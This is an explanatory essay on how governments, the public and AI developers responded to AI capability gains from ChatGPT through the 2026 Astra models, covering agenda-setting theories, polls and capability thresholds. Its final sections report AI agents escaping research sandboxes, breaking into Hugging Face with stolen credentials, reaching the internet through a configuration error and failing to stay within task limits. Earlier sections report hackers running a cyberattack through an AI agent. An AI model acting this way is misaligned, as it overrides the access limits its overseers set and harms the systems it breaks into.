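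Kingdon's account explains the contrast between Brussels and Washington well. Both had the same problem and similar headlines, but only the European Parliament had a bill it could amend. The reaction to a second model would depend less on the size of the advance than on who was in office and which proposals were ready. It might be weaker, since policy windows close when officials believe they have dealt with a problem, and many governments had just acted on AI. It might also be faster and more detailed, since specialists had been drafting rules since 2023. Because the theory allows both outcomes, it is more useful for explaining a reaction afterwards than for forecasting one.

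In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Much of the time, a small group has what they called a "policy monopoly", which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as control over both how people define an issue and which institutions may deal with it. Large changes come when the monopoly breaks down. Nuclear power was one of their main cases. Americans had seen it mainly as progress but began to see it as a danger, and state governments, courts and other committees took an interest in a subject that a few specialists had run.

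Something similar happened to AI in 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues report that most earlier studies had found news coverage of AI positive overall. After ChatGPT's launch, coverage focused more on danger. The institutions dealing with AI also changed, as an Italian privacy regulator, a Senate judiciary subcommittee and a British prime minister took up the subject. If that was a punctuation, a stronger model in 2024 or 2025 would mostly have led to adjustments, because governments had already created safety institutes, thresholds and reporting rules. Another large change would require those arrangements to fail visibly.

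All four theories allow a larger capability gain to get a smaller reaction, so a weak response to the models of 2024 and 2025 would not favor one theory over another. They differ over what would bring the attention back. Downs allows for only occasional revivals. Birkland would look for a sudden event that shows harm, Kingdon for a change in politics with a proposal waiting, and Baumgartner and Jones for a breakdown of the rules and institutions set up in 2023. An accident that happened just after an election and embarrassed an existing regulator would fit three of the theories, so even the political reaction to AI agents in 2026 may not show which one is right.

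### Did people get used to AI?

Habituation is the tendency to react less to something after repeated exposure. If this happened with AI, later models would have drawn less attention even if OpenAI had made them free at launch.

Polls suggest that people got used to AI without becoming less worried about it. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, 38 per cent said they were more concerned, about the same as the 37 per cent in 2021. That share rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was 51 per cent in August 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025. Meanwhile, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 14 per cent in March 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2025.

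By the time of the December poll, ChatGPT had already passed a million users, yet concern had hardly moved, so the 14-point rise came during the following eight months of news coverage, new products and expert warnings. By mid-2025 concern had stopped rising but had not faded. Pew's question does not measure how often people think about AI, though, and a person can remain concerned for years while seldom thinking about it.

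Search data would measure attention more directly, but they are easy to misread. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a rise of several orders of magnitude in public interest after the launch, based on Google Trends from October 2021 to October 2023. Google Trends scores each week from 0 to 100 relative to the busiest week, so it can hardly show a rise of more than about a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude. Many people also reach ChatGPT by typing its name into Google, so high search volume in 2025 or 2026 may reflect routine use rather than new interest. Searches for each new model's name in the week after its release would better test whether the public had grown used to new models.

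By 2026 the scholar Bareis thought that excitement over chatbots was probably past its peak, although the hype continued. This was an impression rather than a count, and it did not cover AI agents.

Attention can also fade because fewer people are left to join the conversation. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that the Twitter conversation about ChatGPT became more critical over its first two months, mainly because sceptical people joined it. They found little sign that the early enthusiasts had changed their minds. When a technology is new to the public, many people discuss it for the first time. Fewer such newcomers remain when a later model comes out, so it may start a smaller conversation even if they are as excited as those of 2022.

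Hatz and colleagues think it reasonable to expect further large jumps in officials' support for regulation, rather than habituation, because advances in AI tend to be sudden. But support has less room to rise than it did. Among Democratic local officials, it was already 84 per cent in 2023. Across all officials, it rose 18 points to 74 per cent, and another rise of that size would bring it to 92 per cent. Any further change would have to be in how strongly officials hold the view or which rules they want.

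### Was the attention hype?

A rival explanation is that firms and the press produced the excitement. Bareis bases this argument on the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. In his account, OpenAI invited users to ask ChatGPT anything, though the chatbot could not look up facts. Elon Musk called it "scary good" on Twitter. The New York Times published a transcript in which Bing's chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife, and its headlines described an arms race between companies. He regards the open letters about extinction that followed as the height of the frenzy.

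Bareis found that the newspaper used the language of battle more than the executives did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told one of the newspaper's reporters that talk of a race worried him. Pichai had an obvious interest in appearing responsible, but the newspaper chose its own headlines.

This evidence shows how people exaggerated, but it can't show how much attention the exaggeration caused. Bareis chose the speakers because they were prominent and selected the articles by hand from several hundred search results. He doesn't compare ChatGPT with a product that received the same publicity and failed, or one that succeeded without it. BlenderBot is also hard to reconcile with his explanation, because Meta was far larger and better known than OpenAI and could have promoted a chatbot at least as well.

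Rauchfleisch and colleagues take a middle position. They call the launch a carefully staged media event but also stress that people could form opinions from their own use of the chatbot, which is unusual in debates about AI. "Carefully staged" seems too strong for a free research preview that OpenAI did not expect to be so popular. The company gave o3 a much more elaborate launch, announcing it at the end of a two-week series of product news. If staging were enough, o3 should have caused at least as much excitement.

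Some of the people who raised the alarm probably had nothing to sell. Bareis lists Hinton and Bengio among the influential voices, along with the heads of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. A chief executive who calls a product dangerously powerful may be advertising it. But Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Bengio signed a letter asking companies to stop training larger models, which is unlikely to have been an attempt to promote them.

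Bareis also argues that talk of extinction pushed aside more immediate questions, such as misinformation and the power of a few large companies. The other studies only partly support this. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the darker tone to specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of danger-related sentences that mentioned broad or unspecified threats about doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Bruinsma and colleagues found that articles on short-term risks increased more in Sweden than articles on long-term ones. Bareis's argument is stronger for the Bletchley summit, which was mostly about future systems, than for newspapers.

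### Was it a tech panic?

In May 2023 Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, offered a different deflationary account in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They argued that new technologies go through a predictable cycle of fear. At first few people know about the technology and few fear it. Then campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians repeat one another's warnings until the fear peaks. Once people start using the technology, they discover that the warnings were exaggerated and lose interest in them. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the stage of rising panic and asked lawmakers to hold off on new rules aimed at it.

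Printed books, recorded sound and film all once caused public alarm. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for murder and suicide. In the 1920s, newspapers blamed jazz for delinquency, and a German physician blamed it for tooth decay. These fears now look silly, and they show that intense public concern is poor evidence of real danger.

The history of recorded music is less comforting than Grady and Castro suggest. They say that fears of job losses among musicians proved unfounded, but they also report that 55.9 per cent of the music on American radio in 1942 came from recordings. Live players would otherwise have filled at least some of that airtime. Most of the public got used to records, but the musicians had a real grievance. Their union refused to make records in 1942 and ended the ban after winning royalties for its members.

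A list of past panics also leaves out the warnings that turned out to be right. Doctors and factory inspectors warned about asbestos decades before governments restricted it, and it did not become safer as people got used to it. Any estimate of how often early alarms are mistaken has to include those about asbestos and leaded petrol as well as those about novels and jazz.

The cycle predicts that fear should fall as people use the technology. In the Pew surveys, fear had not fallen by June 2025, although the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT more than doubled between March 2023 and early 2025. Grady and Castro could reply that their cycle has no fixed length, since the panic over novels lasted most of a century, but then it gives legislators little help in deciding how long to wait. The gramophone also stayed much the same while people got used to it, but AI has kept changing. Someone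 who lost their fear of ChatGPT in 2023 by using a chatbot that gave wrong answers would have learned very little about an AI agent that can break into other people's computers.

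## What followed o1, o3 and the first agents?

Governments made many decisions about AI between September 2024 and December 2025, but few were responses to a new model. Witnesses and scientific advisers told officials about o1 and o3, but Congress reacted faster in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its tools to run an espionage campaign.

The table gives a clear official mention of each release if there was one within about six months. Operator, OpenAI's first consumer agent, could use websites in its own browser.

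| Release | Date | Official mention |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, 17 September 2024 |
| o3 announced | 20 December 2024 | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | None in Stanford HAI's timeline |
| o3 released | 16 April 2025 | None in Stanford HAI's timeline |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | None in Stanford HAI's timeline |
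| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | None in Stanford HAI's timeline |

The timeline, which Stanford HAI compiled for its 2026 AI Index, has 30 entries on the major policy news of 2025, and none gives a model's release as the reason for a decision. A senator's question about Operator or a regulator's letter about GPT-5 would probably have been too minor to include. The timeline also ends in December, less than six months after ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 came out. It is therefore fair evidence that no major measure responded to these releases, but officials could have mentioned them without appearing in it.

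### o1 in Washington and Sacramento

Five days after OpenAI released o1-preview, four people with inside experience of AI companies testified before the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Sam Altman in 2023. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, told the senators that the company's new system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He also called o1 the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

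OpenAI trained a special version of o1 for the contest. It finished near the middle of the field under the contest's limit of 50 attempts per problem, and reached the gold-medal standard only when the company allowed 10,000.

The subcommittee did not call the hearing because of o1. PublicNow (2024) carried the notice on the day of the model's release, with the witnesses already chosen. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, described it as the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), neither Blumenthal nor Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, named o1 in his opening statement. Blumenthal spoke about election interference, fake sexual images, voice-cloning scams, and predictions that AI could match human intelligence within one to three years. He also promoted a licensing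 plan that he and Hawley had first published in 2023. Saunders supported parts of that plan, so o1 became a new argument for it.

Much the same happened in California, where legislators had passed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, about two weeks before o1-preview came out. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have made companies liable for harms their models caused and required a "kill switch". Yoshua Bengio had already defended it in August in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). Business Insider's *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024) quoted him after the release as saying that o1 reasoned far better than earlier models, and that AI's ability to deceive called for much stronger safety tests. Firstpost connected his warnings to SB 1047. AI Safety Newsletter's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* covered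 both the veto and o1, and noted that OpenAI itself had rated the model a "medium" risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, seventeen days after the release. He did not name any model in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said AI's capabilities were growing at an impressive pace. But he objected that the bill selected which models to regulate by their cost and the computing used to develop them, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

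Both supporters and opponents of the bill could have cited o1. Bengio saw it as a more dangerous model that needed stricter testing. But much of its improvement came from later training and from extra computation while answering, and a threshold based on the size of a training run could miss such gains. Newsom did not make this argument, though it would have helped his case. Senior Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had publicly opposed the bill, and technology companies had lobbied against it. If that opposition was decisive, better evidence about o1 would probably not have saved the bill.

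### o3 and the scientific advisers

Governments heard about o3 through a body they had set up after ChatGPT. The countries at the Bletchley summit had agreed to support an international scientific report on AI safety, and 96 experts worked on the first full edition. They finished writing on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced o3 fifteen days later. Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), therefore added a note about o3 before publication in January.

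In the note, Bengio described o3 as significantly stronger than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests. On one test of abstract reasoning, it had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to remember that AI had improved since the experts wrote their risk assessments. But he said nobody outside the company had information about o3's real-world abilities, so he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

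Bengio's note is the best evidence that governments noticed the reasoning models. It appeared within six weeks of the announcement, in a report written for policymakers. Its effect on policy is much less clear. The report recommended no specific policies, and the foreword by the French and British ministers responsible for AI mentioned growing capabilities but named no model.

The note also conflicts with the standard Newsom had set in his veto, that rules should rest on empirical evidence. Bengio wrote that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances without much scientific evidence. Newsom's standard is hard to meet when a company can release the next model before researchers have studied the effects of the last one.

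By October 2025 the advisers had decided that a yearly report was too slow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published an early update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which credited many of the year's biggest gains to reasoning methods rather than larger models. The chair and lead writers explained the decision to a wider audience in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November. The advisers published three times in eleven months instead of once a year because the models were improving so quickly, though a faster reporting schedule is not regulation.

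### A free Chinese model and a costly agent

The reasoning model that drew the strongest political reaction in early 2025 was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January. Bengio's note cited it as a sign that such models were becoming cheaper to use, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app before the end of the month, and in February members of the US House introduced a bill to ban it from government devices.

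R1 was roughly as capable as o1, so it was not a capability gain in the strict sense. But anyone could use it for free, it had apparently cost little to build, and it came from China, which American politicians saw as a rival. Officials did act in response to this reasoning model, but mostly because of its price, its origin and its handling of personal data.

Few people could try Operator, because OpenAI launched it only for American subscribers paying $200 a month. It came out on the day Trump signed his order on removing barriers to AI. ChatGPT agent, launched in July, reached more people, but they also had to pay.

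Officials could have known before ChatGPT agent came out that OpenAI was worried about its next models. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company expected in June 2025 that some successors of o3 would reach a "high" level of risk. This meant that, without safeguards, they might help people with little training create known biological threats. Trump's January order had asked for an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and the White House published it almost exactly on schedule, so its release six days after ChatGPT agent need not have been a response.

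### What governments did in the same months

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI one month after OpenAI announced o3. The Republican Party had promised to do so in its platform of July 2024, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. At the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, 60 countries endorsed a declaration on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

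Congress then considered restricting state AI laws. The House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Trump pursued the same aim with his December order.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, five days before GPT-5 came out. Legislators had set that date in the AI Act more than a year earlier, so the timing was not a response to the new model.

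California came closest to acting on the risks that worried Bengio and Saunders. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report on 17 June 2025. A press release on the California State Senate website cites the report as a basis for SB 53, a new bill by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who reveal serious risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

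More capable models may have influenced this law indirectly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, quotes the experts' conclusion that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control "has grown". Some of that evidence probably came from the models of early 2025, and OpenAI had released o3 two months before the experts' report. But Newsom had sought the experts' advice before o3 existed. The bill was also weaker than SB 1047, and ARI complains that it does not require developers to reduce the risks they disclose.

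### GPT-5 and the talk of a stall

OpenAI released GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users, including free users, and many disliked it. The software that decided when the model should reason at length failed on the first day, so GPT-5 seemed weaker than it was. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, an older model some users were attached to, then restored it for subscribers after users complained. Others had expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and some concluded that AI progress had stalled. Within days David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong and that the leading models were converging on similar performance.

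Measured capabilities kept improving. GPT-5 was a moderate improvement on o3, released less than four months earlier, and a very large one on GPT-4, the model people were likely to compare it with because of its name. The October update by Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models could solve over 60 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, up from 40 per cent in late 2024. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test with thousands of expert-level questions, the best score rose from under 5 per cent in early 2024 to about 26 per cent in August 2025.

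Hacking ability increased especially quickly after GPT-5's launch. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76 per cent in November. OpenAI built the later model for programming, so the comparison may overstate how much its models improved in general. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress had stopped that summer.

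Some evidence also supported the people who were disappointed. According to the same October update, one study found that reasoning models' scores dropped by as much as 65 per cent when researchers rephrased the questions. In another, the top reasoning model solved none of the hard problems in a programming test designed to exclude memorised answers, unless it could use outside tools. Models also did much worse on realistic office work than on most benchmarks. People who found GPT-5 little better for everyday tasks may have been right about those tasks but wrong to conclude that AI in general had stalled.

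Some people who wanted stricter rules feared that GPT-5's launch would undo the effect of o1 and o3 on policymakers. Sacks's comments show that talk of a stall reached the White House, but there is little sign that it changed policy. The House had already voted in May for the ban on enforcing state laws, well before the launch, and Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after it. But SB 53 was already far advanced by August, so its success is weak evidence of how a new proposal would have fared.

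### Harm drew a faster response

In late August 2025, American lawmakers and regulators increased their scrutiny of chatbots after a teenage boy's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. The widely reported lawsuit concerned his conversations with GPT-4o, which was then more than a year old. In October, California passed a law on companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners. Concern about these products had been growing before the lawsuit, but had more to do with children and dependence than with any advance in capability.

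On 13 November Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a campaign two months earlier. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human involvement. Thirteen days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to testify. He would be the first person from Anthropic to appear before Congress about the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

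Two senators reacted almost as fast. On 2 December, Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director about the attacks (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). Cybersecurity Dive reports that they asked how the government was tracking and responding to hackers' use of AI. Rob Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes a joint hearing of House subcommittees two weeks later, where Logan Graham of Anthropic was one of four witnesses. The hearing took place 34 days after Anthropic's report, while Altman's 2023 hearing came five and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

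Lee, writing for a company that trains security professionals, puts the attack's targets at about 30 in the United States. The senators' letter describes 30 targets that included government agencies in several countries, so Lee probably overstates the scale of the attack on the United States.

The House committee treated the episode mainly as a problem of Chinese espionage. It also invited Google and a quantum security company and asked about quantum computing and cloud services as well as AI. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) adds that the hearing would cover how AI could strengthen national defences. Members who opposed regulating AI companies could support all of this, which may be one reason the committee acted so quickly.

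### Why the models drew so little reaction

The timing supports the view that the gains were hard to see more than the view that a new US government stopped caring about them. Within days of o1-preview's release, while Joe Biden was still president, experts raised the alarm and most politicians and voters took little notice, as we would expect if ordinary people could not see the gains. Altman wrote in August 2025 that, before GPT-5, 7 per cent of ChatGPT Plus subscribers and fewer than 1 per cent of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. Most people, and probably most legislators, had no experience of what had improved.

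GPT-5 shows the limits of this explanation. It gave free users easier access to a reasoning model, and Altman said the share of them using such models each day rose to 7 per cent. Many people still found the launch disappointing. Seeing a better model may not have been enough to impress people who had come to expect one.

Attention was also already high, so we would expect steady activity with no jump at each launch, because officials hear about new models through existing hearings and institutions. o1 and o3 both fit this pattern. Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley summit, gave a similar reason for doing less. In November 2025 he told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that governments should not regulate because companies were working well with the security researchers in London who tested their models. Sunak had just become an adviser to Microsoft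 and Anthropic, so he was not neutral. High attention does not explain why R1 and the espionage campaign still led to new bills, letters and hearings.

Competition with China and industry lobbying would have discouraged new rules under either party. Both were at work before the change of government. Michigan Public's report on the 2024 veto mentioned the burden on companies and the global AI race. By 2025, according to Stanford HAI, industry supplied 37 per cent of the witnesses at congressional AI hearings, more than any other group. Fear of China also helps to explain why Congress reacted strongly to R1 and the hacking campaign. But lobbying explains the shortage of rules better than the shortage of attention, because lobbyists can block a bill more easily than they can stop a senator from asking about o3. Lobbyists also failed to save the ban on enforcing state laws, which many technology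 companies wanted.

The change of US government in January 2025 is the obvious explanation for the end of Biden's executive order. It does not seem to be the main cause of the wider shift away from regulation, because California and Europe moved the same way. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed California's SB 1047 four months before the new administration took office, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

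The new Congress and White House may have prevented a delayed reaction to o1 and o3. Congress left Washington to campaign soon after o1-preview came out, and OpenAI announced o3 just before Christmas. ChatGPT had also come out between an election and a new Congress, but the best-known hearing on it took place the following May. If the new Congress and White House had been more interested in AI safety, Congress might have held similar hearings on the reasoning models in the spring of 2025.

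## How did AI developers react?

When ChatGPT became famous, OpenAI's competitors mostly sped up. From late 2023 the leading developers also wrote rules tying safeguards to measured capability, and they have since applied those rules to several models. The training pauses of 2026 had other causes. OpenAI stopped work twice after its agents escaped their restricted environments, and Anthropic delayed a model it had not yet begun to train.

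### The race after ChatGPT

Google had helped develop the technology behind ChatGPT but, as MarketBeat (2023) noted, was cautious about who could use its own versions. That changed within weeks of the launch. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", fearing that chatbots might replace traditional web search. Sundar Pichai moved some teams to AI products, according to Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022). The company also asked its founders for help, as Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. Pichai later said the phrase was not his, though Fortune (2023) pointed out that he had not denied the episode.

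Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Mollman (2023) reported that Google was caught off guard by how quickly Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Google presented its own chatbot, Bard, that same week. One of Bard's sample answers was wrong, and shares in Google's parent company fell 9 per cent in one day, a loss of about $100 billion, according to Tercek in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. Google nevertheless released Bard about six weeks after Microsoft's launch.

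Several reports suggest that companies accepted more risk to move this quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), drawing on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, reported that Meta staff had circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI products and that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harm. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, reprinted from The New York Times, describes two Google reviewers who tried to stop the company's chatbot in March because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. It also reports that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, and that both companies went ahead despite the objections.

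Much of this testimony comes from employees who objected, and a shorter review is not necessarily worse. But the accounts come from three companies and agree on the direction of the change.

The Microsoft warnings date from about May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have given Microsoft the idea of a chatbot, though it may have brought the launch forward. ChatGPT's influence on Google is clearer, because Google had held its technology back until a rival's product became popular.

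Public attention to ChatGPT threatened Google's main business, and the obvious response was to release its own product. That attention led legislators to ask for rules, but it also led Google to look for ways to shorten its safety reviews. A forecast that assumes public attention always leads to caution would get the direction of Google's response wrong.

In December 2025 OpenAI declared its own code red over Google's Gemini 3. Goldman (2025) reports that Sam Altman promised staff a new reasoning model within a week, one that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI hurried because of a rival's stronger model more than because of any new public excitement about AI.

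### How a capability threshold works

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, built on such thresholds, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies adopted their policies voluntarily, and the procedure is roughly the same in each:

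1. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with this ability would need.
2. It tests new models for the ability.
3. It compares the results with the level it described.
4. If a model has reached that level, the developer adds the safeguards or holds the model back.

In practice the developer often has to act before it is sure that a model has reached the level. Under Anthropic's policy, as Anthropic explained in 2025, the stricter safeguards also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. One can write this rule as:

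safeguards apply if C + m ≥ T

Here C is the measured capability, T is the threshold, and m is an allowance for what the tests may have missed. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 80 and a model scores 72. The model needs new safeguards if the tests could have missed 10 points, but not if they could have missed only 5. Real thresholds are described in words, and the company's own staff judge how large the allowance should be.

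OpenAI's two upper levels for cybersecurity are "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it can develop working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, according to OpenAI's post on strengthening cyber resilience. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

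Public attention is not a factor in this rule, but it probably helped bring the rule about. Governments had been seeking safety commitments from developers since 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a summit in Seoul where companies promised to write such documents. Competition may have helped too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then become more interested in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that the safety standards it spreads are still far too low.

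Attention and competition can therefore explain why companies wrote thresholds, while capability is meant to decide when the safeguards apply.

### Thresholds in use

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its earlier models had baseline protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defences against opportunistic theft of the model. The ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had started preparing them when its newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them, because it thought its next models might (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

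OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it said in the launch announcement that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

By the time OpenAI declared a code red in December 2025, it was also planning as though every new model could reach its High level of cybersecurity capability. It was hurrying to beat Gemini 3 while preparing stricter safeguards, so a single scale from fast to cautious would not describe it well. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

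The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra is the best documented case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level after a few days of internal tests. From then on, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and evaluation.

OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100 per cent. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during it. In trials led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying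 computer.

OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September and still began releasing it that week, but added restrictions because of the rating. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber capabilities. Other users got a version that refused more requests and had monitors that could halt a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

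Two OpenAI decisions on 5 November come close to a controlled comparison of how a model's rating affects access to it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. On the same day it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to every customer in the same access programme for authorised security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Public attention and competition were the same for both models, but their ratings differed. The gap in access was meant to be temporary, since OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved customers in the programme within weeks.

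Anthropic also responded to capability when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing the model's skill at attacking software. A restricted release can also suit a company that is short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September 2026 because of such a shortage.

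The companies adopted these safeguards before or at release, so public excitement about a particular model cannot have caused them. General concern about AI may still have made the companies more careful.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

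OpenAI's accounts of why it slowed down differ slightly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI described the two-week pause as a response to the attack, as did Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The immediate stop came before the Astra results of early August, so the attack must have prompted it. The strictest isolation rules covered Astra because of its possible Critical rating. Both causes seem to have contributed to OpenAI's decision to keep its largest training run on hold until 28 August.

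The attack also revealed a weakness in how OpenAI had used thresholds. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, which implies that it was not using them in the evaluation. Its monitoring had covered the work it considered riskiest but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring, which required roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its current framework.

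In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents tried to escape from OpenAI's research environments during the pause, and that some reached the live internet through flaws OpenAI then repaired. Training resumed on 1 October.

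OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. Such tests measure how a model tends to behave and are separate from capability thresholds, which concern what it can do. A very capable model might pass one kind of test and fail the other. The series continued after the halt, since Epoch's trial of six models on its own work included a GPT-6.2 Astra.

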